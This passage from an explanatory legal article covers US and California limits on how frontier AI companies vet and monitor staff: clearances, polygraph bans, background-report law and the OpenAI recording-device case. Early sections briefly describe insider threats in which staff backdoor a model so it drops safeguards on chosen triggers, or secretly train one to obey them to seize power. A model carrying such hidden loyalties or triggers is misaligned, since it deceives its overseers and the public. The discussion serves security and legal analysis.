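# Legal limits on how private employers may vet and monitor frontier AI staff

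## What a security clearance involves and what a private employer lacks

Frontier AI companies are private firms that train the most capable AI models. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Senators and security specialists have urged them to guard against spies among their own staff, and the obvious example to follow is how governments vet people who handle state secrets. In clearance-style screening, a private employer uses those methods without the authority a government has.

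US law permits much of this vetting and monitoring but forbids some of it. Separate federal and California statutes govern lie detectors, background reports, questions about health and finances, discrimination by national origin or citizenship, and workplace surveillance. Export law, by contrast, can require a company to find out an employee's immigration status before sharing certain technology with them. Legislators wrote most of these rules long before frontier AI models existed.

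The most sensitive thing an employee can access is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever copies the weights has the model, and the company cannot get the copy back. Some staff also work with the training code, the software that turns data and computing power into a model, or with unreleased models that may be stronger than anything on sale. A researcher on a training team may need all of this every day, while a recruiter needs none of it.

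Employers worry about theft, sabotage and a grab for power. In the simplest case, theft, an employee copies the model's weights and gives them to a rival or a foreign state. A saboteur could alter the training code or data so that the model fails, or drops its safeguards, in circumstances the saboteur has chosen. A person or small group inside the company might also use a very capable model, or secretly train one to obey them, to take control of the company or even of a country.

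Screening works better against some of these dangers than others. A foreign spy may have contacts and payments that an investigator can find, but someone planning to seize power may have a spotless record and could well be one of the executives who approve the vetting policy. Vetting staff also does little to prevent break-ins from outside. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) describes a report that found both companies lack sufficient protection against sophisticated state-backed attacks.

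### How the government clears a person

A security clearance is a federal agency's decision that a person may have access to classified information. People cannot apply for one themselves. An agency has to sponsor the person for a post that requires the access, or a company with a classified contract has to request the clearance for an employee. Such companies may request clearances only for staff who need them for that work, and federal rules bar them from building up a reserve of cleared people.

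The first step, sponsorship by a government agency, rules out most frontier AI work. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces, commissions or controls. Weights that a company trained for its own commercial use generally fall outside that definition, so an agency has no basis to sponsor a clearance for a job with access to them. An AI company with defense contracts can have cleared employees, but their clearances are for the contract work.

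A security clearance also requires US citizenship under Executive Order 12968, which has set the basic terms for clearances since 1995. An agency may give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to particular classified material, but that access is not a clearance.

The sponsored person then completes Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages covering topics including past addresses, relatives, debts and drug use. They also sign releases that let investigators collect records. Knowingly giving a false answer is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

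Investigators, most of them working for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check the answers. For a Secret clearance they rely largely on records from police, courts, credit bureaus and the FBI. For Top Secret they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant, such as former colleagues, neighbors and divorced spouses.

The file goes to an adjudicator, an official who decides under Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD-4. The Director of National Intelligence issued this directive in 2016, and agencies began to apply it in June 2017. It consists of thirteen guidelines:

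- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence
- foreign preference
- sexual behavior
- personal conduct
- finances
- alcohol
- drugs
- psychological conditions
- criminal conduct
- handling of protected information
- outside activities
- use of information technology

Each guideline lists facts that count against an applicant and facts that can outweigh them. Unpaid debts, for instance, raise a concern under the guideline on finances, but the adjudicator can set it aside if the applicant fell behind after losing a job or getting an unexpected medical bill and then dealt with the creditors responsibly. The adjudicator weighs the whole person rather than adding up points, and considers how long ago something happened, how old the applicant was and whether it is likely to happen again. Access has to be clearly consistent with national security. Because any remaining doubt counts against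 the applicant, an agency can turn away someone who has done nothing wrong.

Some posts add a polygraph, notably at the CIA and the National Security Agency. Many cleared people never take one.

Vetting continues after a clearance is granted. Agencies used to reinvestigate people every five or ten years, depending on the level of clearance. Under continuous vetting, automated systems check criminal, financial and other records while a person is in the post, and an alert can reopen the case. Cleared people must also report certain events, including foreign travel.

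A person who is refused a clearance has some recourse inside the executive branch. The agency normally gives written reasons and a chance to reply, and a panel or hearing office can reconsider. Courts offer less. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a laborer at a submarine refit base in Washington State had lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court held, 5–3, that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the refusal. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting whether someone might betray a secret is a judgment for the executive branch.

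Federal appeals courts have since applied the same reasoning to many discrimination claims that would require a judge to second-guess a clearance decision. Courts can still hear claims that an agency violated the Constitution.

None of this deference extends to an employer's own choices. The federal appeals court that covers California drew this distinction in *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011). The Defense Department had refused a clearance to an engineer of Iranian descent, and Raytheon, a defense contractor, dismissed him. He said that the company had kept other engineers who also lacked clearances. The judges agreed to hear the claim because it concerned Raytheon's conduct and not the department's refusal. They then ruled for Raytheon because he had not shown that it treated comparable colleagues better. An AI company choosing who may access its model weights usually has no agency decision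 behind it, so it has even less basis for claiming deference.

### What a private employer has instead

A private employer seldom has to justify its hiring and firing decisions, which gives it one large advantage over an agency. Employment in California, as in nearly every state, is at will. Either side may end a job of no fixed length at any time, and the employer may reject or dismiss a person for any reason the law does not forbid, even a poor one. For example, a company could decline to hire someone because a reference sounded lukewarm. It owes the candidate no hearing, and usually no explanation, unless a statute requires one.

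The legal limits on private employers come from exceptions to their general freedom to hire and dismiss. Statutes forbid decisions based on certain characteristics and restrict some ways of gathering information. California courts also let employees sue over a dismissal that violates a fundamental public policy, such as one for refusing to commit a crime. An employer can give up part of its freedom by contract, for example by promising to dismiss only for good cause.

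An agency deciding on a clearance has to follow published criteria and procedures, but its judgment on the merits is close to final. A company can write its own criteria overnight, but has to defend them in court if a rejected candidate plausibly claims that the real reason was unlawful. National security is a strong defense for an agency, but when a company invokes it, a court will treat it mostly as a business reason and test it like any other.

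The company also has fewer investigative tools than the government. It cannot search the FBI's or the intelligence agencies' files at will, so unless the government agrees to help, it depends on public records, commercial background firms, references and what candidates choose to disclose. It cannot obtain a warrant for anyone's private messages. Lying on a company form does not by itself expose a candidate to a federal false-statement charge, though the company can withdraw the offer.

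Most of the large American AI companies have staff in California, where they generally have to satisfy both federal and state law. Many federal employment statutes set a minimum and let states protect workers further, so a practice that federal law permits may still be illegal in California. Federal law overrides a California rule only where Congress has said so, where a company could not obey both, or where the state rule would obstruct the federal scheme. For instance, if federal export law actually forbids a company to show someone a file, a state discrimination claim cannot force the company to show it. The employee's place of work usually decides which state's law applies, so a company with offices in several states may need several versions of its vetting policy.

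### What the companies say they do

AI companies have said little publicly about how they vet staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays what Anthropic and OpenAI told the Financial Times for an article of November 24, 2026. Anthropic said it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. OpenAI said it takes protecting its technology, data and people seriously "as a matter of national importance", nearly the same words it had posted after an employee's arrest in October. In Constantin's account, neither company specified which records it checks or what would disqualify a candidate.

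According to the Financial Times, OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has brought in former intelligence officials to look for "internal risk" among its employees. In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, Ma (2026) counts 33 people whom Anthropic hired for counterintelligence functions in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. These recruits know how a clearance investigation works, but their previous employers had legal powers that their new one does not have.

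Much of the reported effort goes into limiting access, which requires no judgment of character. OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures raise far fewer legal problems than asking about a person's debts or relatives, as long as the company does not grant access based on nationality.

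Anthropic's securities filing, made before its shares began trading in November 2026, describes the threat in more detail than either statement. The company wrote that people "seeking employment under false identities" have targeted it and that it expects more of them. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join. Ordinary identity checks at hiring would catch an impostor, but they would not help if a foreign government began threatening an honest employee two years later. Agencies built continuous vetting for that second case.

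Congress has also added pressure. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Senator Jim Banks wrote to nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*, the senators asked each company how it detects and guards against Chinese espionage, manages insider threats from China, secures sensitive information about its models, and would notify the government of a security threat. Vetting falls under the question on insider threats.

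The letters from the two senators do not change anyone's legal duties. A company that tightened its screening in response would still be accountable for the results under the same discrimination and privacy statutes. This matters in practice because the letters focus on China, and the quickest way for a company to look responsive would be to scrutinize Chinese employees more closely.

### The OpenAI recording device

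The subject came to wide attention through a case at OpenAI. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about September 30, 2026. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port. Its contents were encrypted, and OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about September 28. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked for the company as an engineer since July 2025. Security cameras had shown him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it.

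Some later reports say the device was planted on October 5. According to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026), cameras filmed the accused employee back in the room that day, checking behind the television for a recorder that was no longer there.

Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, a form of wiretapping with a maximum sentence of five years. The government can prove this offense without showing that any foreign state was involved. Economic espionage, theft of trade secrets and acting as an unregistered foreign agent are separate federal crimes. As of early December 2026, press accounts mentioned no charge for any of them, although officials had presented the arrest as a counterintelligence success.

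The Washington Post reported on October 15 that Alfozan held a green card. His lawyers say he has been a lawful permanent resident since 2020 and had a naturalization interview scheduled for November, according to Newsday's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026), an Associated Press report. In the same report, prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and that a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave the country after the arrest. The defense says he bought the family's original one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for a paternity leave in Saudi Arabia.

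Prosecutors have since said that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings, some with AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content (The San Francisco Focal, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). If true, this would make an innocent explanation of the device less plausible, but it would not show who the recordings were for.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in jail, then on November 24 allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to Holcman's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted $1 million bail after judge questions evidence* (2026). In the motion for release, Alfozan's lawyers said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation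 is not complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. On November 25, they asked the court to send him back to jail, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives December 3 as the hearing date.

No court has found that Alfozan planted anything. His purpose, if he did, is unproven, and any role for the Saudi government in the recording is also unproven. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

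The case is weaker evidence for clearance-style screening than it first appears. OpenAI found the device through a physical sweep by a specialist team and used cameras to identify a suspect. When the company hired him, he had degrees from MIT and Berkeley, five years' experience at Meta and a green card. The San Francisco Focal dates only one of his exchanges with the royal family member, over WhatsApp in May 2026, ten months after he started the job. A deeper investigation in 2025 might have found earlier contacts, but an employer has no power to obtain private messages, and OpenAI would have learned little even from an honest list of a Saudi engineer's Saudi acquaintances. The arrest has still intensified a dispute over how closely companies should watch foreign-national researchers.

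### Three candidates for one post

A hypothetical example makes the legal rules easier to follow. Three equally qualified people apply for a research job with access to model weights at a frontier AI company in San Francisco.

| Candidate | Citizenship and status | Position in the federal clearance system |
|---|---|---|
| A | US citizen, born in China | Eligible if an agency sponsors the post; any relatives or other ties in China would count under the guideline on foreign influence |
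| B | Saudi citizen with a green card | Not eligible for a clearance; limited access at most |
| C | Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa, a temporary visa for skilled workers whom an employer sponsors | Not eligible for a clearance; limited access at most |

B shares a nationality and an immigration status with the engineer in the OpenAI case, and nothing else. Nobody has accused B of anything.

A federal agency could reject B and C without reading their files, and could reject A because of a doubt alone. The company can't do either as easily. Immigration law limits when an employer may prefer citizens, which matters most for B, and discrimination law protects all three from being refused because of where they or their families come from. Export law may require the company to treat C differently from the other two.

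## Lie detector tests

In a polygraph test, an examiner asks questions while instruments record the person's pulse, breathing and sweating. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars nearly all private employers from using these tests. None of its exceptions covers the screening of researchers, so a frontier AI company may not test candidates for research jobs.

An employer may not require, request or even suggest that an employee or applicant take a lie detector test. It also may not use or ask about the results of one, or dismiss, reject, discipline or threaten people for refusing a test or because of their results.

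The ban on asking about lie detector results applies even if a previous employer gave the test lawfully. Many people who leave the intelligence agencies took polygraphs there, and an AI company that asks one of them in an interview how the test went breaks this rule. A security team recruited from those agencies might ask the question without thinking.

A candidate's consent does not make a prohibited test legal. People can give up their rights under the Act only in a signed settlement of a pending complaint or lawsuit, so a contract clause agreeing to periodic tests has no effect. Under the Labor Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart A—General*, an employer also breaks the law by leaving a polygraph in the interview room to encourage confessions, or by hinting that it might use one. The same rules apply the Act to employees of any citizenship status, so C, who is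 on a temporary visa, has as much protection as A.

The Labor Department can fine an employer up to $26,262 for a violation. Older summaries give $10,000, the amount in the 1988 text. That figure also remains in one paragraph of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart E—Enforcement*, shortly before the current one. The department normally adjusts the fine for inflation every January. It made no change for 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026), because a lapse in government funding had stopped federal statisticians from producing the price data the formula needs.

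If the department counted a request to each of 500 researchers as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $13 million, which a large AI company could afford. But the department can also ask a court to stop the testing. Anyone affected can sue within three years, alone or on behalf of others in the same position, for a job, lost pay and possibly legal fees.

### Testing a suspect

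One exemption lets an employer ask a current employee, but not an applicant, to take a polygraph test during an investigation of a particular loss. It covers only polygraphs, which must record heart, breathing and skin responses continuously and simultaneously under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024). Voice analyzers and other devices remain prohibited. The employer must meet every condition in the statute, most of which the Labor Department explains in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart B—Exemptions*.

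The business must have suffered an economic loss or injury from a specific incident. The statute's examples include theft, industrial espionage and sabotage, and the regulations add misappropriation of trade secrets. An employer may not test people to find out whether anyone has stolen something. For example, a warehouse owner who is short of stock, even by an unusual amount in one month, has no grounds for a test until he or she can identify particular items that somebody took deliberately.

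The employee must have had access to the property, meaning an opportunity to cause the loss or to help someone else cause it. Property includes computer data, security codes and technical information. A jewelry store's bookkeeper who never handles the stock still has access to it, because they could hide a theft by deleting the stolen watch from the inventory records.

The employer needs reasonable suspicion, which is an observable fact that it can state and that points to this particular employee. Access alone is not enough. In the regulations' example, a worker is told not to open a safe before 9 a.m. If a colleague sees the worker opening it at 7:30 and a piece of jewelry is then found to be missing, the employer may have grounds for a test, but not if the boss had asked for the early opening. Being the only person who knows the combination can be enough, but only once the employer has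 ruled out a break-in and every other explanation.

The company must give the employee a written statement at least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends and holidays. The statement must describe in detail the loss, the employee's access and the grounds for suspicion. For example, writing only that a watch is missing and that the employee had access to it is too vague. Someone other than the examiner, with authority to bind the company, must sign the statement. The company may withhold the name of a colleague who supplied information.

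Further rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart C—Restrictions on Polygraph Usage Under Exemptions* govern the session. The employee may consult a lawyer before each phase, see every question in writing beforehand and stop at any time. The examiner may not ask about religion, racial opinions, politics, sex or union activity. Apart from technical questions that set a baseline, every question must concern the incident. This rules out questions that a counterintelligence officer would usually want to ask, such as those about foreign contacts unconnected with the theft.

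An employer may not act against an employee because of the test chart, or a refusal to take the test, without additional evidence. After a test, it must also interview the employee again and hand over the questions, the charts and the examiner's written conclusions before acting. The protection is limited because the facts that justified the test can serve as the additional evidence. An employer with evidence that strong can usually dismiss an at-will employee without any test.

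A polygraph test may prompt an employee to confess. The company can rely on the confession in dismissing the employee, and it can report an admission of a crime to the authorities. However, it needs a court order or the employee's written permission to give the FBI the polygraph charts.

The police may also run a test of their own. The employer can lend them a room or let the employee leave work for it, but may not pay for the test or receive the results.

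### Four cases at an AI company

Some agencies test their staff every few years, but a company that did this to everyone with access to model weights would be breaking the law, however valuable the weights, because there is no incident and no suspect. The Act's national security exemptions cover only tests that the federal government itself runs, as the court held in *Polkey v. Transtecs* (2005), a case against a Navy mailroom contractor.

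In the second case, the company's logs show that someone copied the weights to an outside server at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The company still has the original, but the theft of a trade secret counts as a direct loss, so the copying qualifies as the required incident. If 200 people could read the file, the company may not test all 200 to see who fails. It needs a fact that gives it reason to suspect one of them, such as a login from the laptop of a researcher who insists that it was switched off all weekend. Even that is weaker evidence than seeing someone at a safe, because outside hackers often steal login details. If the only sign of trouble is an unexplained rise in outgoing data, the company may not test anyone, just like the warehouse owner with a stock shortage.

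The case is harder if colleagues suspect an employee of building a hidden loyalty into an unreleased model, so that it secretly serves that employee. If the company has only a report of a plan, it has suffered no loss, and the regulations exclude indirect losses that are merely threatened. The regulations also contrast this exemption with one that lets companies handling controlled drugs test staff when there is evidence that somebody is planning a theft, but Congress created no similar exemption for AI companies.

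Evidence of tampering could change the answer. A company that found altered training data could argue that the sabotage had already injured it, since it could not safely sell the model and might have to pay to retrain it. This reading of the Act seems reasonable but is untested. By then, though, investigators would have the altered data and the records of who changed it, and would probably learn more from those than from a polygraph. If the suspect were the chief executive, someone else with authority to bind the company would also have to be willing to sign the statement.

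The case of the recording device at OpenAI comes closest to what Congress had in mind. The company had a specific incident, apparently of industrial espionage, and footage of one engineer near a room he had no authority to enter. An employee can have access in the legal sense without having permission, and unauthorized presence can support reasonable suspicion.

The loss is less certain. The contents were encrypted, so OpenAI may not have known at first whether the device had captured anything. But according to the Department of Justice, executives often discussed unreleased research, product plans and dealings with the government in that room. A judge might well accept that a device planted there had already caused some injury.

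A test would probably still have been a mistake. OpenAI would have had to give the engineer, who already had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, two working days' notice and a signed account of what it knew. The FBI alleges that he used his wife's AI chatbot to work out how to plant the device (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). If so, the chatbot record is much stronger evidence than a polygraph chart, but OpenAI would have had no right to demand the record.

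None of this would let a company test B, because sharing a suspect's nationality is not grounds for reasonable suspicion.

### Firms that supply guards

Another exemption lets security firms give polygraphs to job applicants. It covers only employers whose main business is supplying guards, armored car crews or alarm systems, and the regulations require at least half of the employer's revenue to come from such services. A power company that employs its own guards does not qualify, and neither would an AI company, even though the statute mentions national security and proprietary information.

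A contractor that guards an AI company's site might qualify for the exemption for some of its posts. In a regulatory example that comes close to describing an AI lab, the exemption covers a guard whom a security firm sends to protect a restricted office used only to develop and store proprietary research data. It does not cover a guard at the entrance of the same building, because that guard's job is to keep out intruders in general. The contractor could therefore test an applicant for a post outside a locked room that holds the model weights, but probably not an applicant for the front desk.

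The contractor could also argue that sabotage of the site would significantly affect national security. The regulations list computer networks with data important to national security as qualifying facilities, which might include a data center where a company stores its model weights. If a type of facility is not listed, the contractor needs a ruling from the Labor Department before it tests anyone.

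An AI company would gain little by setting up its own guard subsidiary, even though the revenue test applies to the subsidiary and not to the parent. The subsidiary could test applicants for jobs protecting the site, including office staff who would know the security plans, but it could not test researchers. It also could not reject an applicant solely for failing or refusing the test.

### California law

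The federal Act leaves stricter state laws in force. Section 432.2 of the California Labor Code forbids private employers from demanding or requiring a polygraph, lie detector or similar test as a condition of getting or keeping a job. It has no exception for guard firms or for investigations of theft. An employer may still request a test if it first tells the person of these rights in writing.

A company in San Francisco may therefore ask for a test only where a federal exemption applies, and it must accept a refusal. Federal law would let the company count the refusal against a suspected employee when there is other evidence. In California, doing so would look a lot like making the test a condition of continued employment, so the company would be safer relying on the other evidence alone.

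California's Penal Code also forbids anyone to analyze stress in a person's voice to judge whether they are telling the truth, unless the person has agreed in writing beforehand.

### Voice analysis, eye-tracking, questionnaires and video

The federal definition of a lie detector covers the polygraph, the voice stress analyzer and "any other similar device (whether mechanical or electrical)" used to give a diagnostic opinion on a person's honesty. Voice stress analysis is the easiest of the newer tools to classify, because under the Code of Federal Regulations any system that uses it is a lie detector, even if the system gives no opinion on honesty. Calling its output a "confidence score" therefore does not exempt the system from the Act.

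Eye-tracking tests are not on the list. One of them, EyeDetect, uses a camera to measure a person's pupils and eye movements while they answer true-or-false questions on a screen, and software then estimates whether they lied. A court would very likely call it similar to a polygraph, because it is an electrical device that measures involuntary responses in order to judge honesty.

The regulations exclude written and oral honesty tests from the federal ban on lie detector tests, whether or not a machine scores them, along with handwriting analysis. An AI company may therefore ask job candidates whether they have ever taken confidential files from an employer, and may use software to check their answers for contradictions. Using an AI model to analyze only the transcript of an interview probably counts as a machine-scored oral test. If the model also measures voice tremor or facial movements,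 it starts to resemble the devices that Congress banned.

Most of the recent lawsuits concern software that scores video interviews, and nearly all of them are in Massachusetts. The state defines a lie detector test more broadly than federal law does. Its definition, as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025), includes any "written examination" that an examiner uses to help detect deception or verify truthfulness. Employers must also print a warning that lie detector tests are unlawful on every application for a job in the state.

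The best-known case is *Baker v. CVS Health Corp* (2024), in the federal district court for Massachusetts. Brendan Baker applied for a supply chain job at CVS, a pharmacy chain, and recorded a video interview on the platform HireVue. According to Legal Dive, he alleged that software tracked expressions such as smirks and contempt, and that the resulting "employability score" partly reflected a candidate's "innate sense of integrity and honor".

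Judge Patti Saris refused to dismiss the case but did not decide whether the software was a lie detector. CVS had not disputed that point in its motion, according to Associated Industries of Massachusetts (2024), an employers' group. CVS had argued that applicants cannot sue over the missing warning, but Saris held that they can. She reasoned that a warning would have made Baker more critical of the interview, even though it would not have told him that HireVue was a lie detector test (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Using New Technology to Vet Job Applicants*). CVS later settled.

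In October 2025, Judge Brian Murphy dismissed a similar claim against JPMorgan Chase. According to Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal*, the applicant had shown only that HireVue could work as a lie detector, not that the bank used it as one. *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* (Cullen, 2026) reports that the appeal judges seemed doubtful of the applicant's case at a hearing in July 2026.

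In February 2026, Judge William Young let a claim over Amazon's online Workstyle Assessment proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker's Lie Detector AI Claims* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon had said it uses the tool to spot "suspicious behavior" such as plagiarism and fabrications.

These outcomes are consistent if the employer's purpose is the deciding factor, and the federal definition also depends on how someone uses a device. A company has a good defense under either law if it buys interview software to rate how clearly candidates explain their research, but almost no defense if it buys the same software to identify spies.

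The Amazon case could also affect software that checks whether applicants are faking their face or voice in video interviews, which AI companies have good reason to want. Federal law probably permits this software because it examines the image and sound for signs of forgery and does not measure bodily reactions. Its legality is less clear in Massachusetts, where the ban covers any device for detecting deception.

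Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. American companies have to follow this rule in their EU offices.

### How accurate polygraphs are

The ban would hurt AI companies a great deal if polygraphs could reliably find spies. The most thorough review of the evidence is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which the US Department of Energy requested after a spying scare at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The council imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with a polygraph whose accuracy index was 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is better than the research gave reason to expect, as the council found a median of 0.86 in laboratory studies.

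An examiner has to choose how suspicious a chart must look before it counts as a failure. The council calculated results for two settings, a sensitive one meant to catch 80% of the spies and a strict one meant to avoid failing loyal staff.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Everyone who fails | 1,606 | 41 |
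| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |

On the sensitive setting, 16% of loyal employees fail, and they far outnumber the eight spies who also fail. The strict setting classifies 99.5% of people correctly, but an employer could get 99.9% right by trusting everybody without a test. Eight spies would also pass the strict test, and their managers might watch them less closely because of it.

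If an AI company tested 1,000 people who work near its model weights, and one of them was a spy, about 160 loyal people would fail at the sensitive setting. At the strict setting, only about four loyal people would fail, but the spy would have an 80% chance of passing.

Real screening is probably less accurate than the council's estimate. All 57 studies behind that estimate involved specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, where both sides know exactly what a question like "Did you take the file home yesterday?" refers to. Screening questions can be vaguer. An honest researcher who once said too much at a conference may worry when asked, "Have you ever revealed confidential information to an unauthorized person?" The council concluded that even tests about specific incidents are far from perfect, though much better than chance, and warned that trained spies might learn to beat them. The CIA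 officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

The council also cited evidence that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others already believe them guilty. After the OpenAI arrest, a Saudi researcher such as B might have reason to be nervous during a test. The evidence is limited, but it suggests that a polygraph program could wrongly fail honest staff from some groups more often than others.

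The council saw some uses for polygraph screening. People who believe the test works may confess, decide not to apply, or decide not to steal. The council advised agencies that screen anyway to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

Later reviews have not settled the argument over accuracy. In 2011 the American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body, put the accuracy of validated techniques at about 89% for specific incidents and 85% for screening, excluding inconclusive tests. The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the newer research in 2019 and judged that its quality had barely improved and that the council's conclusions still stood. The disagreement matters less for screening, because even if the association's 85% held equally for spies and loyal staff, about 1,500 loyal employees in the council's example would still fail.

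## Background reports compiled by outside firms

Employers barred from using a lie detector can still look into a person's past, and many pay an outside firm to do it. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 lets such a firm report almost anything it finds about a well-paid researcher, but the employer must tell the researcher about the report, get consent, and hand over a copy before rejecting them because of it. California has stricter rules, which a former CIA officer has asked Congress to override so that technology companies can check their staff for foreign influence.

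### What counts as a consumer report

Under the U.S. Code, a consumer report is any communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living, and that someone expects to use in decisions about credit, insurance or employment. The communication can be oral, so a phone call from an investigator counts. Employment decisions include hiring, promotion, reassignment and retention.

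A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for a fee, regularly gathers or evaluates information on people to supply consumer reports to others. The term covers credit bureaus as well as detective agencies that regularly vet job candidates.

If the firm learns about a candidate's character or way of life by interviewing neighbors, friends or colleagues, the result is an investigative consumer report, which carries extra duties. A search of court records alone does not produce one under federal law.

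The FCRA does not cover research an employer does itself. A recruiter may look a candidate up on a public website without telling anyone, but as FindLaw points out, the Act applies if the company pays someone else to search the same website. The Act also excludes reports limited to the speaker's own dealings with the person, such as a former manager's description of working with the candidate.

Courts have put some limits on what counts as a consumer report. A paid LinkedIn feature let employers find people who had worked at the same company as a candidate and ask them for references. In *Sweet v. LinkedIn* (2015), described by the law firm Mintz (2015), a federal magistrate judge in California held that the feature's results were not consumer reports, reasoning that LinkedIn was publishing work histories that its members had posted for others to see.

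### What the employer has to do

Before ordering a report, the company must tell the candidate in writing that it may obtain one. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* requires this notice to be in a document that contains nothing else. CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports* explains that the company may hand over the document with other hiring papers. However, the federal appeals court for California has ruled that the document itself may not include a waiver of liability or notices required by state law, so a company in San Francisco needs separate federal and California forms.

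The candidate must then agree in writing. Nothing in the Act makes a company hire someone who refuses.

Under *15 U.S.C. § 1681d*, the company must give the candidate a further notice if the firm will interview people. The candidate can then ask what the investigation covers, and the company has five days to give a complete written answer.

Before taking adverse action because of the report, the company must give the person a copy of it and a summary of their rights. Adverse action includes any employment decision that harms the person, so moving a current researcher off a project because of a report would count. The Act does not say how long the company must then wait, but many employers allow about five business days. Private employers cannot use the exception that lets federal agencies skip this notice in some national security investigations.

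After the decision, the company sends the candidate a final notice with the name of the reporting firm, a statement that the firm did not make the decision, and instructions for getting a free copy of the report and disputing mistakes. The copy sent before the decision matters more, because the firm normally has 30 days to look into a dispute and the job may have gone to someone else by then.

A company that willfully breaks these rules owes each affected person between $100 and $1,000, even without proof of loss, and a court can add punitive damages.

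### How far back a report may go

The Fair Credit Reporting Act keeps most old information out of background reports, but it lifts those limits for jobs with a salary of $75,000 or more. Congress set that figure in 1996. Practically every research job at a frontier AI company pays more, so the federal limits hardly affect these companies.

California has no salary exception. According to the text on Counsel Stack, employers may receive older records only if a government regulator explicitly requires them to check for those records. The senators' letters to AI companies are not such a requirement.

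| Information | Federal law, salary under $75,000 | Federal law, $75,000 or more | California, any salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcies | 10 years | No limit | 10 years |
| Civil suits | 7 years, or until the time limit for suing has passed if that is later | No limit | 7 years |
| Arrests without a conviction | Same as civil suits | No limit | Only while the case is pending |
| Convictions | No limit | No limit | 7 years after sentencing, release or parole |
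| Other adverse information | 7 years | No limit | 7 years |

The last row could greatly affect the reporting of foreign ties. Suppose that candidate C, the Chinese citizen on a temporary visa, took money until 2016 from a Chinese talent program, a state scheme that pays researchers for their expertise. If this counts as adverse information, a firm reporting under California law could not mention it in 2026, although federal law alone would allow it. The firm could still report a current contract between C and the program.

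These limits apply to the reporting firm, so a company may consider an old news story that its own recruiter finds, unless another law forbids it.

### California's stricter law

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) resembles the federal Act but covers more. Under the text on FindLaw, a report is investigative if the firm obtained information on a person's character or way of life "through any means". An electronic search of criminal records therefore counts, even without an interview. Bare credit histories fall under another California statute, but the state's supreme court held in *Connor v. First Student* (2018) that both statutes can apply to one report. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) notes that the employer may then have to comply with both.

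California law, like federal law, requires the company to provide a separate written disclosure and get the candidate's written consent. The California disclosure must contain more information, including who will compile the report, what the investigation will cover and how the candidate can inspect the firm's file.

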